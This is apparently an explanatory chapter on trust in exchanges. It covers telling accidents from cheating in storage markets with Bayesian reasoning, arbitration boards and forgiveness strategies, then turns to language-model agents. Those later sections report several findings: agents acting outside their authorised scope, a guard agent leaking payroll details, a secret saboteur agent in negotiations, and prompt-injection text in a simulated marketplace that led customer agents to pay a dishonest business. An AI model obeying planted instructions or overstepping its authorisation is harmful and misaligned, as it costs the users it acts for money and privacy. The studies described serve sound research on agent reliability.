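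Bohnet and Zeckhauser also considered that people might dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger. They thought a dislike of betrayal was more likely, partly because employers in other experiments had paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. *What you don't know won't hurt you* raises another possibility, that earlier designs had picked up a general dislike of losses.

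A more basic criticism concerns the question itself. People's answers should not depend on the odds they expect, and Polipciuc and Strobel (2021) set out to check this in *Testing the elicitation procedure of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*. The results in *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* show that the answers do depend on those odds, because the same people named lower minimums when their prospects were worse. The students in Boston knew nothing about the marbles but had some idea of how other students behave. If they expected better odds from a person than from the bowl, they may have named a higher minimum for that reason alone.

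Experiments that asked people to choose, rather than to name a minimum, have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2012), Fetchenhauer and Dunning offered a gamble with a 46 percent chance of success, and more people accepted it when a person decided the outcome than when a lottery did. The odds also had less influence on decisions to trust than on decisions about the lottery. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* describes two more laboratory studies, with 841 participants in total. Participants saw the same chance of winning in both games and again risked their money more readily on a person. One explanation is that people feel uneasy about showing a stranger that they distrust him.

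These later studies deserve more weight on the question of strangers, because they had many more participants and dealt with the problem of expectations. A general reluctance to risk betrayal therefore looks doubtful, though some people may well feel it. Neither finding transfers easily to the storage market. A buyer who picks from a list on a screen insults no seller by choosing another, and such feelings don't affect a program that chooses for her unless its owner designs it that way. For a program without them, *p*(1 − *W*) > *s* is a reasonable rule as it stands.

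The law treats accidental and intentional losses differently. Bohnet and Zeckhauser point out that the parties to a contract can exclude liability for accidental harm but not for intentional harm, and that courts can punish intentional wrongs more severely. A seller who has deleted a file therefore has good reason to say that his disk failed.

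## Telling bad luck from bad intent

A seller who deleted a buyer's photographs will blame a disk failure, just as a seller whose disk really failed would. If neither can offer evidence, the explanation does not help the buyer tell which happened, and she has to rely on how common each cause is.

### The probability that a failure was cheating

Suppose 1,000 buyers pay, 80 percent of sellers are trustworthy, and outside failures stop 10 percent of exchanges. Outside failures ruin 100 purchases. The other 900 depend on the seller, and the untrustworthy 20 percent of sellers cheat, which ruins another 180. Of the 280 buyers left without their files, sellers cheated 180, or 64 percent.

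Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in symbols. It divides the probability of cheating by the probability of a failure from any cause. Cheating requires that no outside failure happens first, which has probability 1 − *W*, and that the seller is untrustworthy, which has probability 1 − *p*. A failure from any cause has probability *W* + (1 − *W*)(1 − *p*). If *G* is the probability that a failed exchange was due to cheating, then

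*G* = (1 − *W*)(1 − *p*) / [*W* + (1 − *W*)(1 − *p*)].

If 90 percent of sellers are trustworthy instead of 80, there are still 100 outside failures but only 90 cases of cheating, so *G* falls to 47 percent. The more likely explanation for a missing file therefore changes from fraud to an accident.

| Probability of an outside failure, *W* | *G* if 50 percent of sellers are trustworthy | *G* if 80 percent are | *G* if 90 percent are | *G* if 99 percent are |
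|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.8 percent | 99.5 percent | 99 percent | 91 percent |
| 0.1 | 82 percent | 64 percent | 47 percent | 8 percent |
| 0.3 | 54 percent | 32 percent | 19 percent | 2 percent |

The failure rate in the top row is close to the monthly rate for Backblaze's drives. When drives are that reliable, a missing file usually means the seller cheated, even if only one seller in a hundred cheats.

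*G* describes what happened in one exchange. A buyer who is wondering whether to use the same seller again needs to know what type of seller he is, and that can have a different answer, because untrustworthy sellers have accidents too. When 90 percent of sellers are trustworthy, 190 of the 1,000 purchases fail:

- 90 because the seller cheated
- 10 because an untrustworthy seller had an accident before he could cheat
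- 90 because a trustworthy seller had an accident

An accident is therefore the more likely cause, with 100 cases out of 190. But the seller is also more likely than not to be untrustworthy, again with 100 cases out of 190. The buyer could reasonably believe that he did not cheat her this time and still look for someone else.

All this assumes that she knows *p* and *W*. Balke and Eymann suggest estimating *W* from past records, such as average network breakdowns, and simply assume that everyone knows *p*. A market's records, however, show how many exchanges failed rather than why. If *F* is the share that failed, the formula reduces to

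*G* = 1 − *W*/*F*.

With 28 percent of exchanges failing and *W* at 0.1, *G* is 64 percent, as before. If *W* is 0.15, *G* falls to 46 percent, so a modest error in the estimate of *W* changes which cause is more likely. An estimate based only on network breakdowns leaves out worn-out disks, so it makes careless sellers look like cheats.

Evidence about the particular case can outweigh these averages. Suppose the electricity company confirms a power cut in the seller's street that night, and that such a confirmation is nine times as likely after an accident as after cheating. A *G* of 64 percent means odds of 1.8 to 1 that the seller cheated. Dividing by nine gives odds of 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17 percent. An error report from the seller's own machine would change the odds much less, because a cheating seller can fake one.

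### A court that knows only the averages

A third party who has to settle the dispute may know no more than the buyer. Güth and Ockenfels (2000), in *Evolutionary Norm Enforcement*, asked what a court in that position could still achieve. In their example, an investor puts money into a risky project and, if it fails, can't tell whether the entrepreneur exploited him or was unlucky. Balke and Eymann apply the same model to storage markets and call the court an arbitration board.

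The court game adds one step to the trust game with failures. A buyer who gets nothing always complains to the board. The board knows *p* and *W* but has no evidence about the individual seller, so it calculates *G*. If *G* is above one half, the board convicts the seller and he must pay the buyer compensation, *C*. Otherwise it dismisses the complaint. Güth and Ockenfels consider this rule fairly realistic for civil law, where a court decides for whichever side is more likely to be right.

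When 80 percent of sellers are trustworthy and *W* is 0.1, *G* is 64 percent, so the board convicts after every failure. Of the 280 sellers it punishes, 100 (36 percent) had an accident, and 80 of those would have delivered if they could. When 90 percent are trustworthy, *G* is 47 percent, so the board dismisses every complaint, including those of the 90 buyers whose sellers cheated them.

The 36 percent figure depends on untrustworthy sellers continuing to cheat even though the board is certain to convict them. They will if *C* is smaller than their gain from cheating, *r* − 1, which is 0.5 on the seller's scale or 2 euros in the storage example. If *C* is larger, even an untrustworthy seller does better by delivering. Every failure is then an accident, so the board punishes only unlucky sellers. But a board that noticed this would stop convicting, and cheating would become profitable again.

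Güth and Ockenfels deal with this by following the market over time. The board convicts as long as

*p* < (1 − 2*W*)/(1 − *W*),

which is 89 percent when *W* is 0.1. Below that level, conviction makes cheating unprofitable and the share of sellers who keep their agreements rises. Above it, the board dismisses complaints, a cheat earns 1.5 where an honest seller earns 1, and the share falls. The market therefore settles at 89 percent, with accidents and cheating causing equal numbers of failures. This requires *C* to be at least *r* − 1. If it is lower, cheating pays even after a conviction, and honest sellers disappear as they did without a board.

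Balke and Eymann summarise this result confusingly. In one sentence, they credit the board with cultivating trustworthy behaviour in general and blame it for fostering strategic behaviour by all players. The second description fits the original model better. The 89 percent includes both sellers with a conscience and sellers who deliver only while they expect a conviction. Güth and Ockenfels add that when penalties alone make everyone comply, honest people earn no more than others, so honesty for its own sake may die out, which would matter wherever enforcing an agreement costs too much.

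Their later article, *The coevolution of morality and legal institutions* (2005), lets legal insurance evolve alongside morality and the court's rulings. It concludes that courts are crucial when traders cannot recognise one another's types, even if the courts are no better at recognising them, but may become useless when traders can.

Making *C* larger than *r* − 1 does not raise the 89 percent, because above that level the board convicts nobody, however heavy the penalty. The standard of proof does affect it. The figures in the table come from Güth and Ockenfels's formula with *W* set to 0.1.

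| Value of *G* above which the board convicts | Long-run share of sellers who comply | Accidents as a share of failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 96 percent | 75 percent |
| 50 percent | 89 percent | 50 percent |
| 75 percent | 67 percent | 25 percent |
| 90 percent | 0 percent | 10 percent |

A board that wants more honesty has to punish more accidents. In the last row, the board convicts only when it is nearly certain that the seller cheated, so it never convicts anyone. Even if every seller cheats, one purchase in ten fails by accident before the seller can cheat, so *G* never rises above 90 percent. At the other extreme, a board could convict after every failure, whatever the cause. All sellers would then comply, but honest ones would pay for failures caused by storms and power cuts. Güth and Ockenfels calculate that honest sellers would still want to trade as long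 as *C* is at most (1 − *W*)/*W*, which is 9 here, or 36 euros.

Balke and Eymann extend the game so that buyers can choose whether to complain, pay a fee if they lose and carry legal insurance. Insured buyers get better legal advice, and in their cases the board convicts at a value of *G* below one half. If the insurance is cheap enough for buyers to keep, the share of sellers who comply settles at the value the same formula gives for this lower standard. Balke and Eymann say that this arrangement, unlike the simple board, cultivates cooperation. But the improvement seems to come entirely from convicting on weaker grounds. With a standard of 25 percent for insured buyers, 96 percent of sellers would comply, but three out of four failures would be accidents.

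A board that smooths its decisions avoids the sudden change from convicting everyone to convicting no one. In Güth and Ockenfels's example, it convicts with a probability equal to *G*, so a seller whose failure is 30 percent likely to be fraud has a 30 percent chance of conviction. The size of the penalty now matters. With a *C* of 1, or 4 euros, the market again settles at 89 percent, but with a *C* of 2 it settles at 96 percent. However, two sellers with identical cases can get opposite verdicts.

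Fewer outside failures would help under any of these rules. The ordinary board sustains 98 percent compliance when *W* is 0.02, but only 57 percent when it is 0.3. Better equipment therefore prevents losses and also makes honesty easier to enforce.

### How long to hold a failure against a seller

Many buyers have no board to complain to, but they can refuse to buy again. Earlier, the prospect of further sales was enough to keep a selfish seller honest from week to week. But outside failures can also cause files to go missing, so a buyer who leaves after every missing file will eventually leave a seller who did nothing wrong.

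The figures below are a calculation for the storage example, not a published result. The seller has no conscience, *r* is 1.5 and *W* is 0.1. The buyer pays monthly, and the discount factor is 0.9, here meaning a 90 percent chance that she will want another month. A month with an outside failure earns the seller nothing, as in Balke and Eymann's model. The buyer can't tell accidents from cheating, so she responds to both the same way.

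If the buyer never stopped buying, the seller would have no reason to be honest. An honest seller would earn an average of 0.9 in the first month, and each later month would count for 90 percent of the one before, so his total would be 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9.

Now suppose she leaves for good after any failure. The seller gets this month's payoff and a future with her only if nothing goes wrong, so the value of the relationship to him, *V*, satisfies

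*V* = 0.9(1 + 0.9*V*),

which makes *V* about 4.7. This deters cheating, but it costs an honest seller almost half of what the relationship was worth. Even if he never cheats and she always wants another month, there is a 72 percent chance that she will leave him within a year.

A milder response is to resume trade after 90 percent of failures, chosen at random, which makes *V* about 8.3. The seller would still be worse off cheating, because he would gain an extra 0.5 now but face a 10 percent chance of losing future trade worth 7.4, an average loss of 0.74. Instead of choosing at random, the buyer could pause trade for exactly one month after every failure, which has the same effect on the seller with these numbers.

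| The buyer's response to failures | Value of the relationship to an honest seller | Average future loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| She never stops buying | 36 euros | None |
| She leaves for good after any failure | 19 euros | 17 euros |
| She resumes after 90 percent of failures | 33 euros | 3 euros |
| She leaves after two failures in a row | 34 euros | 2.50 euros |

Since cheating once gains the seller 2 euros, each of the last three rules deters him. Leaving after two failures in a row deters him only because accidents are fairly common. A seller who cheats this month risks an accident next month that would end the relationship. If *W* were 0.05, that risk would cost him only about 1.40 euros on average, and he would cheat whenever the previous month had gone well. A buyer with a very reliable network should therefore not ignore single failures.

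If any of these rules works as intended, the seller never cheats, so every failure the buyer punishes is an accident, and she can work this out. She has to punish failures anyway, because if the seller knew she would always excuse him, he would start deleting files.

Forgiveness is harder to justify when sellers differ in honesty and are easy to replace. Suppose that 90 percent are trustworthy, that the rest always cheat, and that a new seller's first delivery fails. The chance that he is trustworthy is now 47 percent, so another month with him is worth about 6.40 euros to the buyer. That is slightly more than the 6 euros it costs, but a month with an untried seller is worth 12.15 euros, so she should switch. In a large market, honest sellers will therefore lose customers to bad luck, which reduces what they can expect to earn by staying honest.

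If she has no other seller, trying him once more is worthwhile. A second failure in a row would raise the probability that he is untrustworthy from 53 to 92 percent, as long as the two failures have separate causes. If both result from one broken cable that takes two months to repair, they should count as one failure.

### Leniency in the laboratory

People who know that mistakes happen become more patient. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested this with 384 participants at Harvard in 2009 and 2010. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player could give up 2 points so that the other gained between 3 and 8. After each round, the pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another.

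In most sessions, the computer reversed some choices at random. Players knew how often this happened, and the computer told them when it had reversed one of their own choices. They saw only the other player's final move, so a defection could be deliberate or the result of a reversal. The table gives results from the last four pairings of each session, for the version in which cooperating brought the partner four times what it cost.

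| | No errors | One choice in 16 reversed | One choice in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 78 percent | 82 percent | 59 percent |
| Kept cooperating straight after the partner's first defection | 42 percent | 77 percent | 66 percent |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing the partner | 19 percent | 47 percent | 32 percent |

The smaller amount of noise did not reduce cooperation, but the larger amount did. At both levels, players were more willing to excuse a first defection than players without noise, although the difference was only marginally significant at the higher level. Many wrote afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an error. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the study.

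Noise also made players consider more of the past rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that strategies using at most the previous round made up 76 percent of play in games without errors, including some from earlier experiments, but only 33 percent in games with errors. The best-known of these short-memory strategies is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If two households that store each other's files both play tit-for-tat, one accidental deletion leads to a deliberate one in return, and the two can keep alternating deletions until another accident breaks the pattern.

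Many players instead waited for two or three defections before responding. This protects against accidents, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit a partner who punishes only after two defections in a row, doing better against that partner than another patient player would. In the version with more errors, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 23 percent of participants defected every time.

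Patience also depended on how much players could gain from cooperation. When cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost the player, no equilibrium with cooperation existed, and players cooperated 32 percent of the time. With larger benefits and the same error rate, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time.

These players knew the exact error rate and could not leave a bad partner for a new one. A buyer of storage usually has many sellers to choose from and only a rough idea of *W*, so she may well be less forgiving than the players in the laboratory were.

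### What machine records can settle

Better records could spare the buyer some of this guesswork, although, as Aiyer and colleagues noted, silence leaves less evidence than a wrong answer.

A machine that hasn't replied may only be slow, so programs usually wait for a fixed time and then treat the request as failed. Suppose an honest seller's machine answers 99 percent of requests before the deadline. If the buyer checks on her file every day, the seller has a 26 percent chance of missing at least one deadline in a month. A longer deadline would reduce these false alarms, but the buyer would learn of real losses later. The longer deadline would also give a selfish seller more time to put off the work, as some Ethereum validators did with the four seconds they had before the committee voted.

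Wrong messages are easier to deal with. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that keeps a secure record of the messages each node sends and receives. If a node departs from its protocol and a correct node observes the effects, the others eventually detect the fault and can prove which node caused it. A correct node can always defend itself against a false accusation. The design is intended for systems that cross organisational boundaries, where the owners may not trust one another.

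The method depends on signed messages and on other nodes that can check what the correct program would have sent. When a message is missing, those nodes can only repeat the request and suspect the silent node. If it answers late, they have to drop the suspicion.

The buyer may also say that the seller never answered, while he says that she never asked. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, mention this kind of dispute as one that a detection system can resolve. If several other machines pass on her request and none of them gets a reply, a fault in her own connection is no longer a good explanation, but a power cut at the seller's house still is.

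Even a proven fault does not reveal a motive. If the seller's machine returns a damaged photograph with a valid signature, the record shows that his machine was at fault, but not whether he altered the file, an intruder did, or his disk was wearing out. PeerReview treats all of these as Byzantine faults. This is enough for an engineer who wants to remove the machine from the network, but a board that fines only cheaters also needs to know the cause.

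Volunteer-computing projects such as SETI@home have the same difficulty. Some volunteers overstated their work to climb the leader board, but an overheated processor or faulty memory chip can also produce a wrong result without the owner noticing.

When several computers vote on the answer to the same task, the result shows which one is probably wrong but not why. The pattern of errors can help explain it. Two computers with unrelated hardware faults will rarely return the same wrong answer, so identical errors suggest that the owners are working together or that their machines share a bug. A computer that gets one task in a thousand wrong seems more likely to have faulty hardware than one that answers every task instantly and wrongly.

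Such checking uses up a lot of the volunteers' capacity. In *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, Kantert (2018) compared his system with BURP, which renders animated films on volunteers' computers. When nobody was attacking, his system completed about 90 percent more work because it sent out fewer copies of each task. It also kept almost all results correct as long as colluding attackers controlled no more than half of the computers. Once they had a majority, they could outvote everyone else, and BURP did slightly better.

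### When overload looks like refusal

The wrong judgements discussed so far have led, at worst, to an unfair penalty or a lost customer. Kantert describes how such judgements can bring down a whole system, which he calls a trust breakdown. He considers a network whose members do jobs for one another and rate each other on how cooperative they are.

The breakdown begins when several attackers join at once and temporarily overload the system. Members stop accepting jobs, including jobs from honest partners. Those partners take the refusals as uncooperative behaviour, so they lower the refusing members' ratings and try to isolate them. The refusing members then find that nobody will work for them either, and they lower their own ratings of others. Soon every member works only for itself. According to Kantert, such systems usually do not recover.

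The formula for *G* shows how large the misjudgement can be. Suppose that 90 percent of members are cooperative and that outside causes normally stop 10 percent of jobs. During the overload, a shortage of capacity stops 60 percent of jobs, so 64 percent of all jobs fail. Only 6 percent of these failures are due to uncooperative members. A member that still assumes the normal 10 percent would attribute 84 percent of the failures to uncooperative members and conclude that most of its partners had become uncooperative.

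This mistaken belief becomes true because members that expect refusals begin to refuse. By the time the overload has passed, their low ratings of one another are accurate. The two households that kept deleting each other's files were in a similar position, but here the reprisals spread to members that had never dealt with the original attackers.

In Kantert's own design, the members elect a manager that monitors who works with whom and how they rate one another. When the system moves away from its goal, the manager changes the rules that members follow. In a sensor network under attack, this kept message delivery above 95 percent, compared with 30 percent in the reference experiment.

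Such a manager has the advantage of seeing many failures at once. A member with three partners notices only that all three have turned it down, while the manager can see that hundreds of members began refusing in the same hour. If members decide independently, it is very unlikely that so many would choose to stop cooperating at once, and an overload is a much better explanation. But in an open system, members with different names may not be independent. A single owner could run a hundred sellers, take payment through all of them and switch them off on the same night, which might look to the manager much like an outage at a shared data centre.

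## When the trading partner is a language-model agent

The programs in the earlier examples did what their owners had written them to do. If the seller's program deleted a file, he had planned it, been careless or had an accident. A program that runs on a language model leaves more room for doubt, because its owner describes the task in ordinary language and the model works out the steps. The model reads a message, uses a tool, such as one that moves files or makes payments, reads the result and decides what to do next. The seller might tell such an agent to rent out his spare disk space at a profit without saying when it may delete a file.

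The rational-agent model treats a program and its owner as one player with one set of payoffs. This assumption is harder to defend when the owner does not know what the program will do.

### Four reasons for a missing file

Suppose the seller's agent deletes the buyer's photographs after two weeks. The table gives four possible reasons.

| Why the agent deleted the file | Nearest category | Where the category strains |
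|---|---|---|
| The owner told it to take payments and store nothing | Strategic | It fits |
| The owner told it to earn as much as possible, and it gave the space to a customer who paid more | Strategic | The agent broke the agreement, but the owner never chose to |
| It took "one month" to mean "until the end of this month" | Neither | Nobody chose to break the agreement, and no outside event occurred |
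| A stranger's message convinced it that the buyer had cancelled | Parametric | The outside event was somebody's deliberate act |

In the first case the agent is only a tool, and the buyer faces the same dishonest seller as before.

In the second case, the answer depends on who counts as her partner. Under Balke's definition, strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the partner will choose to keep the agreement. The case fits that definition if the partner is the agent, but looks more like faulty equipment if the partner is the owner. The difference matters because a fine or a lost customer hurts the owner, who can respond only by changing the agent's instructions and may not know that they need changing.

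Agents can also fail to comply inside a closed system. Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 and OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 both describe agents that acted outside their authorised scope while the company that built them was running them. Even an owner who writes all the instructions therefore cannot assume compliance.

When a seller's language-model agent misreads a task, the error resembles carelessness, such as putting off replacing an old disk, because the seller could make it less likely by paying for a better model or having a second program check every deletion. But some errors will remain at any price he can reasonably pay, and for the buyer these are equivalent to outside failures, which occur with probability *W*.

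The fourth case is known as prompt injection. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and other people's messages as text, and it may follow an instruction in a message it should only have read. For an honest buyer and seller, an attack is an outside event, but unlike storms, attacks probably become more frequent when the files are worth more. The attacker may also be one of the parties. If the buyer hid a sentence in her own file that got the seller's agent to refund her, she would have committed the breach.

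An agent can also break a rule by being too helpful. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had one agent guard confidential information while another asked for help with a task. In one example, a project manager's agent needs the total monthly payroll to plan a budget. The guarding agent should return only the total, but it may add each employee's name and salary. The researchers ran 1,488 such exchanges across 19 scenarios with models from four families, and set the guard's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Higher trust helped the agents complete their tasks but also led them to disclose more, though the increase in disclosure varied from system to system.

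The design partly explains that result, because the trust setting also controlled how readily the guard refused requests and how much detail it gave. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, was already old and small in 2025. Still, the payroll case is hard to classify, because the guard disclosed the employees' salaries even though it had nothing to gain and no outsider had tricked it.

### A dishonest seller or an unreliable one

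Balke and Eymann's sellers have fixed types, so a trustworthy one stays trustworthy as long as the temptation to cheat does not change. A language-model agent may do the same job well one day and badly the next, because the model usually generates text partly at random and because the agent has received other messages in between.

When sellers all run the same language model, it changes what a buyer can learn from experience. Suppose that in each of two markets, 10 percent of deliveries fail because of the seller. In the first, one seller in ten always fails. In the second, every seller runs the same model, which gets one job in ten wrong at random. In either market, a new seller has a 90 percent chance of delivering. After a failure in the first market, the buyer should switch sellers, because that seller will fail again. In the second, she gains nothing by switching, because that seller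 has the same 90 percent chance of delivering next time as every other seller.

Real markets will contain a mixture of agents. An agent's past record becomes less informative when its owner replaces the model behind it, which the owner can do without telling anyone. If many sellers use the same model, one misleading message may deceive all of them.

### Buying and selling in a simulated market

Language-model agents can also act for buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The simulation covers two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

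Each customer wanted one to three items, such as particular dishes, and one or two features, such as parking. A complete order was worth twice the average price of the items to her, and an order that lacked any item or feature was worth nothing. If her dishes cost 20 dollars on average, a complete order was worth 40 dollars, so buying it for 18 left her 22 dollars better off. If she wanted parking and the restaurant had none, she lost the 18 dollars.

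When the agents had to run their own searches, those using the larger commercial models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored features. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result.

As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, by 44 percent with GPT-5, and by 65.4 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet-4. However, the researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

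Agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model and the trade, they chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. In a storage market this could favour cheats, since a seller who never intends to store anything can answer without checking for free space.

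The researchers then let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others wrote text that imitated instructions from the system. Sonnet-4.5 was almost immune to all of it. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The customer then loses both because the seller lied and because her own agent acted on the lie.

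Another small model, Qwen3-14B, mishandled the task even without being deceived. In seven trials that the researchers read, its agents stopped before paying, confused their own role with another, or bought far too much.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that customers lost out because of their agents' mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. Their experiment was likely to lead to that conclusion because they told each customer's agent to serve its customer and ended each purchase at payment, so no seller could take the money and then fail to deliver. The experiment provides useful evidence about the steps before the trust game begins, but little evidence about what happens after the buyer has paid.

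Developers have since replaced all the main commercial models in the study. The same trick almost never worked on some models but almost always worked on others sold at the same time, so the figures are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The preference for first offers may persist in newer models, because every model tested had it, but confirming this would require a new test.

### Recognising a saboteur and acting on it

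A buyer making a single purchase may know nothing about the seller, but agents that meet repeatedly can learn about one another. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five agents negotiated over projects such as building a public facility. Each project had five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. A deal needed votes from four of the five agents within 15 rounds. Each agent had private scores for the options and a private minimum score below which it should refuse a deal.

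One of the five agents was secretly trying to prevent a deal. The other four could not be sure why it rejected an offer, because an honest agent may also hold out for a better one. In every game, at least one deal met the minimum of all four honest agents, so they could always have reached an agreement without the saboteur.

The same five parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated each series ten times. After each game the agents rated one another between 0 and 1, and they carried only these ratings into the next game. The researchers tried three ways of rating. In the first, the agent counted good and bad conduct, and a formula turned the counts into a rating. In the second, the agent scored five set criteria, and in the third it chose its own criteria.

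The ratings were quite accurate. By the fifth game, honest agents in the group with two hard bargainers gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5 percent of assessments, whichever rating method they used. But identifying the saboteur did not lead to many more deals. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement when agents chose their own rating criteria.

| What the agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
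|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 47.0 percent | 41.5 percent | 36.5 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Ratings only | 47.0 percent | 46.5 percent | 48.5 percent | 45.0 percent |
| Ratings and advice on using them | 47.0 percent | 53.5 percent | 52.5 percent | 68.5 percent |
| Random ratings and the same advice | 46.5 percent | 46.5 percent | 33.5 percent | 55.5 percent |

Ratings alone produced no statistically significant gains. When the advice was added to the ratings, Grok reached agreement up to 23 percentage points more often than without ratings. Adding the advice to random ratings produced no significant gain, so the advice helped only when the ratings contained real information.

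Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok the advice together with the ratings it had formed without advice. In the group with one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the rating method. Grok's original ratings therefore already contained enough information to reach more agreement, but Grok did not use it without the advice.

The agents' private notes suggest why honest agents rejected deals. Some trusted the proposer but turned down an acceptable deal because they hoped for a better one. Others saw that the saboteur would vote against the deal and assumed it would fail, although the four honest votes were enough to pass it. In one case, an honest agent rejected a deal because it expected another party to reject it, but that party voted yes and the group ended without a deal.

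In the trust game, a buyer pays if it knows that *p* is above *s*. These agents often had the equivalent knowledge but did not act on it, so a model of a market of such agents would need to allow for both sellers who cheat and buyers who misapply what they know.

The result does not hold for every model. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast because these had room to improve. Without any ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash already reached agreement in 94.5 percent of games and almost never accepted a deal below its minimum. Google and xAI have since released newer versions of the two main models. The five parties also kept the same names for 20 games, which an open system cannot guarantee.

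### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Suppose a buyer uses one agent to search for sellers, a second to compare them and a third to pay. The search agent misreads "7 euros a week" as "7 euros a month", the second agent picks that seller, and the third pays about four times as much as the buyer wanted. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that language-model agents can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

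Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a test of how well a language model can find the source of such a failure. It relies on the idea of a decisive error. An agent's mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct one, the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps are allowed to adjust. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

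In the storage purchase, correcting the search agent's reading would have saved the money. A price check by the payment agent would have saved it too, though omitting the check was an error only if the agent should have made one. The rule picks the search agent because it acted first. That convention is sensible for a programmer deciding where to start repairs, but a court might well decide that the payment agent had a duty to check.

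The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three specialists each spent between 23 and 31 hours labelling by hand the agent and step responsible for the failures, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. The best methods of 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 percent. For the failures of Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, the best score for identifying the step was below 9 percent.

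Scores have improved since. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For each step in the record, the model estimates which earlier steps the agent relied on. It then checks whether the agent used that information correctly, and picks the decisive error from the whole record. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the program, which was right.

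The table gives BLADE's results from October 2026 on Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro.

| Failures tested | How the errors arose | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built Magentic-One | By themselves | 58.6 percent | 31.0 percent |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | By themselves | 66.7 percent | 54.0 percent |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Researchers inserted them | 84.0 percent | 80.9 percent |
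| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Researchers inserted them | 59.2 percent | 56.6 percent |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Researchers inserted them | 65.4 percent | 65.4 percent |

The method averages 66.8 percent for the agent and 57.6 percent for the step over the five sets, the best of the eight methods that Guo and colleagues compared. The same model averaged 52.0 percent when they simply gave it the whole record and asked for the decisive step, so the method explains only part of the progress since 2025.

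The two Magentic-One rows are the most revealing because they compare inserted and natural errors on the same system. BLADE found the right step for four out of five inserted errors, but for fewer than one in three natural ones. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each of the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro was made by inserting an error into a successful run, which was kept only if it then failed. The cause is therefore certain, and the rest of the run had worked. A natural failure may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless, and even specialists may disagree about which one mattered. The result for natural errors is probably closer to what a buyer could expect.

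BLADE's warnings show the same gap. When it flagged a step for faulty use of information, that step was the decisive error 59.5 percent of the time in the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but only 11.9 percent in Who&When.

Some researchers doubt that every failure has one culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps several experts' labels for each failure, because blame can be ambiguous. A method's answer may therefore differ from one expert's label but match another's.

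Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 runs in their test cost about $1.90. A small model can also do well after further training. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B and adapted the software around it. On the TraceElephant benchmark, the resulting system's accuracy in naming the responsible agent was 14 percentage points higher than that of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

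In a dispute between strangers, accuracy is the greater problem. An arbitration board that fined whichever agent BLADE named would punish the wrong one in about a third of cases. Even when BLADE named the right agent, the board would not know whether that agent had followed a dishonest order, misread its task or believed a false message, so it would still need an estimate of *G*, the probability that a failure was due to cheating.

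These tests also depend on a complete and accurate record. Their agents worked together on one task, and the researchers could read everything the agents wrote. In a trade between two owners, each owner holds their own agent's record. The buyer sees only the messages that reached her, and the seller has a reason to delete or alter a record that would incriminate him.

### What a signature and a payment prove

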